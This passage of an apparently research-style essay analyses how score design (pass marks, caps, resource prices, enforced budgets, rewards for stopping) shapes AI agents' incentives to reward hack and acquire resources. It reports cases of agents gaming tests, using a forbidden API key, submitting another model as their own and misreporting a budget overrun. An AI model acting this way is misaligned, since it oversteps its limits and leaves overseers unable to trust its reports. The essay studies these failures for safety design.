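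METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the methods found five hacks. The AI monitor caught four and the search for high scores caught three. If the monitor did about as well on o3, better detection on RE-Bench can't explain most of a 43-fold difference. But five cases are too few to be confident of that.

People worked on the same tasks and could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. So a graded reward doesn't make cheating inevitable, although METR notes that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

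Agents also cheat on pass-fail tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) marked each result right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited a loophole, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of its runs. In one task, o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. Cheating can't earn an agent more than a pass on these tasks, but it can make passing easier or more certain.

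Thaman also changed the environment to remove opportunities of this kind, which cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%. The models succeeded as often as before. The scoring stayed pass-fail throughout, so what an agent can reach clearly has a large effect on the rate of exploits, separate from the effect of scoring.

A pass-fail threshold can itself give a model a reason to cheat. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a sales quota that they couldn't reach with valid sales by the end of the quarter. A model could reach it by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. Of the paper's eight settings, this was one of the three in which models cheated most. The models were in a similar position to human salespeople just below a quota, except that the models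 had no honest way to reach it.

METR could isolate the effect of the scoring method by giving o3 the same RE-Bench tasks twice, once with the usual graded score and once with a stated pass mark that it can reach honestly. The scorer would have to be equally visible to o3 both times.

### Telling agents only to optimize

Prasad and colleagues tested whether agents would take a shortcut when they had an honest way to improve. They gave seven AI agents small prediction problems and told them to keep improving a public test score until time ran out. Each problem contained a flaw that agents could exploit to raise the public score, but exploiting it wouldn't help on hidden data.

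In one problem, each row of data might come from a device, and the same devices appear in both the training data and the public test. The quantity to predict depends partly on measurements and partly on a fixed offset for each device. An agent can work honestly from the measurements, or it can look up each device's average in the training data, which includes the offset. The lookup doesn't help with the hidden data, which comes from new devices.

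When the agents were told to get the best score, judges classified 60.2% of their runs as reward hacking. When they were also warned against such shortcuts, the rate was still 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose slightly. Both versions of the instructions prohibited using the test answers except through the scoring program.

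Most agents usually showed some awareness of what they were doing. In about a third of its reward-hacking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether its approach was valid, then submitted the result anyway. Every condition used the same kind of open-ended score, so the experiment can't show whether a pass mark would have stopped the agents from reward hacking.

The answers to the third problem were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% on new data. Yet judges classified only 16.3% of these runs as reward hacking, against 82.5% for the problem with repeated devices. That is surprising if agents cheat mainly because they can't succeed honestly. Part of the difference comes from the judging, because agents often read the forbidden answers while experimenting, and judges counted this as reward hacking only if it affected the final submission. The judges also disagreed most often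 on this problem.

An open-ended task might sometimes discourage cheating by giving the agent an honest way to keep working. In small trials of autoresearch, Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating, even when they pressed the agents for strong results or set impossible targets. They attribute this mainly to autoresearch's clear instructions and strict procedure, but also suggest that an agent has less need to cheat if it can keep making small legitimate changes. If so, this is another reason to give partial credit to agents that can't pass honestly.

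The instructions seemed to matter in their trials of PostTrainBench too. When they removed the four rules against particular kinds of cheating, the agent cheated in four of five runs. In another small trial, asking agents to log each experiment seemed to stop the cheating, but this wasn't reliable. In *BAITBENCH*, every agent was instructed to keep a log, but more than half of the runs still involved reward hacking, and asking agents to assess whether each entry was valid made no difference.

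### Gaming the score and taking resources

None of the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* gave an agent more compute, data or access than it was supposed to have. Gaming a score makes an agent's work look better than it is, whereas taking extra resources may actually improve the work, as it did when Shen's model sent too many requests. Hidden test data can expose gaming, because the faked improvement disappears, but it can't expose the use of extra resources, because a model trained on a stolen GPU does just as well on new questions as one trained on a permitted GPU.

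Agents did both in PostTrainBench, though Rank and colleagues found far more gaming. They counted 23 cases in which agents contaminated their training data with the test, for example by training on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. A contaminated run received the untrained model's score, much as in *INFERENCEBENCH*.

The confirmed case of unauthorized acquisition involved access to another model. Some tests used an OpenAI model for scoring, so agents had a key to OpenAI's paid service, which the scoring program's instructions allowed them to use only for that purpose. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a small model for a creative-writing test and needed example texts. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it couldn't generate them with OpenAI's service and turned to public data instead.

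Training then failed for hours, and the model produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent considered using the service again, this time without mentioning the rule, and ran a program that called GPT-4o mini to write the examples.

Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The agent may have forgotten the rule rather than decided to break it. But its incentive hadn't changed. It saw the value of the service from the start, and Rank and colleagues think that learning from stronger models may be necessary to catch up with the official versions.

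This case also shows that a resource an agent lacks can matter more than one it has plenty of. Most agents in PostTrainBench stopped well before ten hours. When Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, agents often still stopped before ten hours, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. So a designer can't infer from unused time that an agent will respect its limits. The agent may have no use for more time but still benefit from better data.

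One case is too few to estimate how often this happens. The judge that audited the runs checked for contaminated data and forbidden models, so it might have missed other uses of the key. Before the designers added the explicit rule, agents used the key to generate data much more often. They weren't breaking that rule then, but their behaviour suggests they readily use a helpful resource when nothing forbids it.

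Another incident was partly gaming and partly resource acquisition. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the small model as its own work. The official version was public, so the agent didn't break into anything, but submitting it broke the rules of the task and gave the agent the benefit of all the computing the developer had used to produce it.

### Turning graded scores into pass or fail

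METR uses RE-Bench and HCAST tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For this estimate, each attempt must count as a success or a failure, so METR converts graded scores using a pass mark. For HCAST tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is the target METR gave its human testers. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

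Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to the results. If $h$ is the model's time horizon and $t$ is the time people take for a task, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the horizon is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

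The conversion puts very different tasks on one scale but loses information. Suppose people average 0.6 on a task. One agent scores 0.58 in all eight attempts, and another scores 0.65 in four attempts and 0.10 in the other four. The first agent has the higher average, 0.58 against 0.375, but its success rate is zero, while the second agent's is 50%. An agent that far exceeds the human average also gets the same credit as one that barely reaches it.

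When RE-Bench scores were converted to pass or fail, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both had a success rate of 0%, so the converted results can't show which came closer to passing. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the 110 minutes that o3, a stronger model, had under pass-fail scoring. They think the graded method makes better use of the RE-Bench results but overstates recent models' horizons, since getting half the marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

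The human results also depended on how METR set the goal. On HCAST, people had to reach a target, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged some people to guess quickly, or to give up on a task for one where they expected to earn more. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the highest score they could, so reaching a good result early didn't end the task.

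METR's conversion changes the published result but not the agents' incentive. An agent is still told to make a program as fast as possible, and METR applies the pass mark only after the run. The mark could give the agent a reason to stop only if METR told the agent the mark in advance and gave no credit for exceeding it.

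## Targets, caps and resource prices for research agents

A designer can give an agent a reason to stop by telling it the pass mark in advance. The designer can also cap the score, reward the agent for reaching a target with the fewest resources, charge it for what it uses, enforce a fixed budget, penalize overruns, or reward it for stopping and reporting. Designers can combine most of these options, which helps because each fails in a different way.

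### A pass mark

A pass mark works well when the agent can reach it comfortably, as the delivery-route agent can reach a mark of 70 with 8 units of compute. Choosing the mark is hard in research because often nobody knows what an agent can achieve. A designer could run the agent several times within its allowance and set the mark at a quality that nearly every run reaches. If the designer instead set the mark at the average quality of those runs, 80, the agent would fail half the time and could raise its expected score by up to 0.5 with extra compute.

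### A score capped at a target

Suppose the designer pays the delivery agent for the quality of its plans, but only up to 80. The reward is the smaller of the quality and 80, divided by 100. A small improvement in average quality now pays only in the runs that finish below 80, so the value of extra compute is its uncapped value times the chance of finishing below the cap:

$$V'_{\text{cap}}(x) = \frac{0.1}{x \ln 2} \times \Phi\left(\frac{80 - m(x)}{5}\right) = \frac{0.1}{x \ln 2}\,\Phi(6 - 2\log_2 x)$$

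Here $m(x) = 50 + 10\log_2 x$ is the average quality and $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. The agent should buy compute until this equals the price $c$, which gives

$$x = \frac{0.144}{c}\,\Phi(6 - 2\log_2 x).$$

The first factor is the amount the agent would buy without a cap, which is 14.4 units at a price of 0.01. The chance of finishing below 80 at the best amount with the cap is about 54%, so the agent buys 7.7 units.

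| Price per unit | Best amount, no cap | Best amount, cap at 80 | Average quality, no cap | Average quality, cap at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 89 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 144 | 12.8 | 122 | 87 |
| 0.0001 | 1,443 | 17.5 | 155 | 91 |

The cap reduces compute use most when compute is cheap. At a price of 0.1 it changes nothing, because the agent stops long before its plans get near 80. At 0.0001 it cuts the agent's compute use by about 99%. Compute that an agent takes without permission is often free to it, so the lowest prices in the table matter most for unauthorized acquisition.

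Unlike a pass mark, the capped score also rewards partial progress. An agent with very little compute gains from buying each small increase until it reaches the best amount, so training that improves the policy gradually won't get stuck at a low level.

A cap in the wrong place is much less effective. In the next table, the agent has an allowance of 8 units and can take any amount beyond that for free.

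| Cap | Average reward within the allowance | Most that extra compute could add |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | Almost nothing |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.0004 |
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.80 | No limit |

With a cap of 120, the ninth unit of compute is worth 0.017, the same as it would be without a cap. The cap limits the agent's total possible gain but does not change its incentive to take the next unit.

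A cap of 60 has the opposite fault. If compute costs 0.001 per unit, the agent does best by using only 3.9 of its 8 units and delivering plans with an average quality of 70, although the full allowance would have supported 80.

Designers may also be tempted to raise the cap whenever the agent reaches it. In this example, each 10-point rise doubles the compute needed to reach the cap, so ten rises increase it from 8 units to 8,192. If the agent's total reward includes the later rounds, its task is then open-ended even though each round has a target, as with a sales quota that rises whenever the salesperson meets it.

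### A target reached with the least resources

Another option is to set a fixed quality target and reward the agent for reaching it with fewer resources. MLPerf Training, a set of tests that companies use to compare their AI hardware, works like this. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each test measures the time needed to train a model to a stated quality. For a program that plays Go, for example, the target was to win half its games against a saved opponent.

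Such a score gives an agent an incentive to save only the resource that the score counts. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) includes a statement by CoreWeave, a cloud company that trained the same large model on clusters of three different sizes. Multiplying each run's time by its number of processors gives the total processor time it used.

| GPUs | Minutes to reach the target | GPU-hours |
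|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

Training time fell by 64% and GPU use rose by 46%. An agent scored this way would have a strong incentive to acquire more GPUs, even though its target is fixed.

In its entry, HPE used the same single rack but cut the time to train another model from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches of data. The company says this also cut energy use by a factor of ten. An agent that can't add processors has to look for savings of this kind.

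The score should count the resources an agent uses to search for an efficient solution as well as those the solution uses. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, and runs the human records and the agents' programs on the same hardware. Each program may run for up to 60 minutes, but an agent tries many, and together its trials take about ten hours on average. The score compares training times, so an agent isn't penalized for running more trials to find a slightly faster program.

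### A price on resources

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge an agent for time during training. Their agent writes machine-learning programs, some of which take much longer to run than others. The agent's adjusted reward for a program that scores $r$ and runs for time $\delta$ is

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta.$$

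The price $\hat{\rho}$ is an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per minute by choosing well. A slow program therefore has to earn more reward than the agent could have earned with faster programs in the same time.

This price comes from the agent's own results, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 10 minutes and another scores 0.84 in 30. At a price of zero, the second ranks higher, and its score per minute, 0.028, becomes the new price. After subtracting the charge for time, the first program has a net score of 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52 and the second has a net score of zero, so the agent switches to the first. The first program scores 0.08 per minute, which becomes the next price. It still ranks higher at that price, so the price stops changing. Tian and Yang prove that, in a simplified setting, this procedure finds the best possible rate if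 the estimates are exact and ends up near it if they are slightly off.

They used this method to train Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Shen used. They report that, within the same time budget, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% across 20 of 22 MLE-bench tasks and by 85.7% on NanoGPT. They aimed for efficiency and didn't test whether the agent kept to limits on other resources.

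Charging an agent for time but not for hardware can give it a reason to acquire more hardware. If a second GPU halved the first program's running time, the program would earn 0.16 per minute instead of 0.08, with no charge for the GPU.

A price can undo some of the benefit of a cap by giving the agent a reason to seek unmetered compute. A cap of 80 leaves the delivery agent with little reason to want more compute, but at a price of 0.01 it pays about 0.08 for its 7.7 units. If it found an unmetered server, it could save that 0.08 and gain another 0.02 from better plans.

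### A budget that the environment enforces

The environment can also enforce a cap on the resources an agent uses. In *VeRO*, where one agent improves another, every evaluation normally goes through a tool that runs it, deducts it from the budget and blocks further requests once the budget is used up.

*VeRO* also reports one run without this protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to improve an agent that answers difficult science questions. Its instructions were to maximize performance, run at most eight evaluations on the training questions and not look at the test questions. But it had unrestricted access to the computer, and nothing enforced these rules.

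The agent evaluated five versions of the program, then five more, one of which was a repeat. It counted nine, leaving out the repeat, and wrote that this was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared". That makes no sense, because the count of nine already left out the shared version. The agent's final summary didn't correct the overrun. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, it also printed a test question with the correct answer.

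An AI judge flagged ten violations, but six were messages about the same small overrun and the other four concerned test questions. There was only one run, with no comparison under a pass-fail score. It is therefore good evidence that an agent can know its budget and still exceed it, but weak evidence that the open-ended score caused the overrun.

Enforcement would have stopped the ninth evaluation without making it any less valuable, so an agent with a strong enough incentive to run it may look for a way around the tool, as OpenAI's agents did with their network isolation. *VeRO*'s budget also limits only evaluations, not tokens, tool calls or spending on outside services between them, so two agents with the same budget can use very different amounts of computing.

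### Penalties for overruns and rewards for stopping

Shen's penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating, and it is the same for a small overrun as for a huge one. A designer could instead deduct reward for each unit beyond the allowance. If the delivery agent has 8 units and an uncapped score, the next unit adds less than 0.02 to its reward, and each unit after that adds even less. With a deduction of 0.02 per excess unit, any overrun would therefore reduce the agent's reward. If a monitor caught only one excess unit in ten, the deduction would have to be 0.2 for each unit caught.

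*Shortcuts and Boundaries* applies its penalty to the agent's whole history. In one kind of task, an agent that publishes a result with outdated evidence can renew the evidence afterwards, but the violation stays on its record. An agent therefore can't escape the penalty by breaking a rule and repairing the damage later, but an agent that has made a mistake also gains nothing by correcting or admitting it.

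A reward for stopping and reporting can supply that missing reason. Suppose the delivery agent has only 4 units of compute, so it passes the mark of 70 half the time. The designer now gives it 0.6 for a truthful report that its plans aren't good enough. Its expected reward from honest work rises from 0.5 to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8,$$

and the most it could gain by taking more compute falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The report can also include a request for a larger allowance.

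If the reward for reporting failure is too high, the agent will give up too easily. At a price of 0.1 per unit, the 4 units reduce the score by 0.4, so trying is worth only 0.4 overall, while reporting failure at once earns 0.6. The grader therefore has to check that the agent made a serious attempt, or ask for evidence that the task is impossible. The agent also has to recognise that it has failed, and the models in *OWE-Bench* overrated their work so much that many might not have done so.

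### Ten failures to fix: a target or a maximum?

An assignment can sound bounded even though its score is open-ended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten specific failures in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

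Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submit it to a separate evaluator. For each test of the failure, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

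The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that improve results on every test. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, its score is 0.34, compared with an ordinary average of 0.47. If its result on any test stays at the baseline, its score is zero.

The score had a ceiling of 1, which the agents didn't reach, but no target. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the paper gives 82% for the best method. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents worked on ten failures at once and finished with 21.6% and 38.7%. The agents' goal was to maximize the score, so the task was open-ended.

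Limits on time and compute stopped the agents. Each main run ended after 48 hours or when progress levelled off. By then the agents were improving slowly, since on average they had reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

Choosing a stopping time in advance would still have been hard. In one of the week-long runs, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions brought no improvement. The other run had reached 18.3% by the third day and reached 21.6% on the last. Stopping both after three days would have left the first run's final score unchanged but lowered the second's by about a sixth.

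Human work offers one possible target. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents beat the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. Had that been the target, the agents could have stopped within a working day. But on deception, Anthropic reports that the human researchers closed only 20% of the gap, so stopping there would have given up most of what the agents achieved. (The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.)

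Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery" and concluded that trying again was sensible. If the task had set a target, an agent that had already reached it would have had no reason to rerun, though one just below it would have been more tempted. The other cheating involved copying the format of the tests or misleading the reviewer, so none of the categories involved taking extra compute. That is encouraging for enforced limits, though Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

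The study also had pass-fail checks, and the agents' best methods used much of the leeway they allowed. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models got worse on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In one of the week-long runs, another check rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. The winner only just passed it, and the submission with the highest score, 48.0%, failed it. The agents may not have done this deliberately, since searching for the highest score tends to worsen any other result that only has to pass.

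### The case for uncapped scores

The best argument against caps is that they can end a search before it finds anything remarkable. Nobody can set a sensible target for a discovery without knowing what is possible. At a compute price of 0.001 per unit, a cap of 80 saves the delivery agent 131 units but lowers the average quality of its plans by 35 points. That loss may not matter for delivery routes, but in a search for a new drug or a better way to train honest models, a similar loss might exclude the very result the research was meant to find.

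Capped scores also can't be used to rank systems once enough of them reach the cap. Chen and colleagues left out tests on which a small model already scored 0.9 or more, because there was too little room to improve, and they note that such tests need replacing as models get better. MLPerf avoids this problem by setting a target quality and ranking companies by the time they take to reach it, but this makes time the open-ended score.

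Competition adds to the pressure to remove caps. Companies use their MLPerf statements to advertise improvements: Lambda reports training a model in 11.59 minutes instead of 14.25, and AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain over its first entry. If one AI laboratory caps its agents' scores and its rival doesn't, customers may see only that the rival's product is better. Laboratories are most tempted to remove the cap when compute is cheap, which is also when the cap does most to limit resource acquisition.

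Part of the case for uncapped scores confuses measuring an agent with rewarding it. A developer can publish the full quality of an agent's work while rewarding it only up to a target. The agent then has no reason to exceed the target, so the published figure will understate what it could do. Developers would still need some uncapped tests, but they could run these rarely, in environments with strictly enforced limits, and use capped scores for routine training. This would help with ranking, but it wouldn't remove the commercial pressure or help much with discovery.

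### Open-ended goals for people, bounded pieces for agents

Research can stay open-ended if a person keeps the open-ended goal and gives agents limited tasks. For example, the person might want a model to be as honest as possible, but ask an agent only to close 30% of the gap on certain tests, using at most ten GPU-hours, and then report. The person reads the report and decides whether to continue and how much compute to allow for the next task. The project has no fixed end, but no single agent has a reason to gather resources for all of it.

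Chen and colleagues suggest a looser division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. The agents' search would still be open-ended.

The stricter division takes more of people's time, which is already scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents to work on an open research problem because they had far too few researchers to pursue all their promising directions. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. At the human researchers' rate, spending 15 minutes reviewing each of roughly 150 methods would cost about $5,600. Ten reviews, one at each tenth of the gap, would cost $375, so the division is affordable only if the pieces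 are fairly large.

Human direction may not improve the results. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. A laboratory that wants only the highest score would have little reason to pay for the extra supervision. The main benefit of supervision would be that somebody has to approve each increase in resources.

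To get this benefit, the designer has to keep the pieces separate. If an agent's reward adds up over the whole series and the agent knows that a harder piece will follow each success, it may start gathering resources for later pieces. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study kept notes from one attempt to the next and could see a leaderboard of the best methods so far, which worked like a target that rose with every success. Giving each piece its own reward and resource allowance would prevent most of this stockpiling.

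It is harder to know when a piece of research is finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people can't easily check. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, the results could look convincing and contain serious unnoticed errors. A pass mark on such a task rewards an agent for whatever persuades the reviewer.

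Splitting the work can make this worse, because small errors accumulate. If each of ten pieces independently has a 5% chance of containing a hidden error, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Bounded pieces are therefore better suited to work with a trustworthy test, such as making a program faster, than to a question like whether a new model is safe to release.
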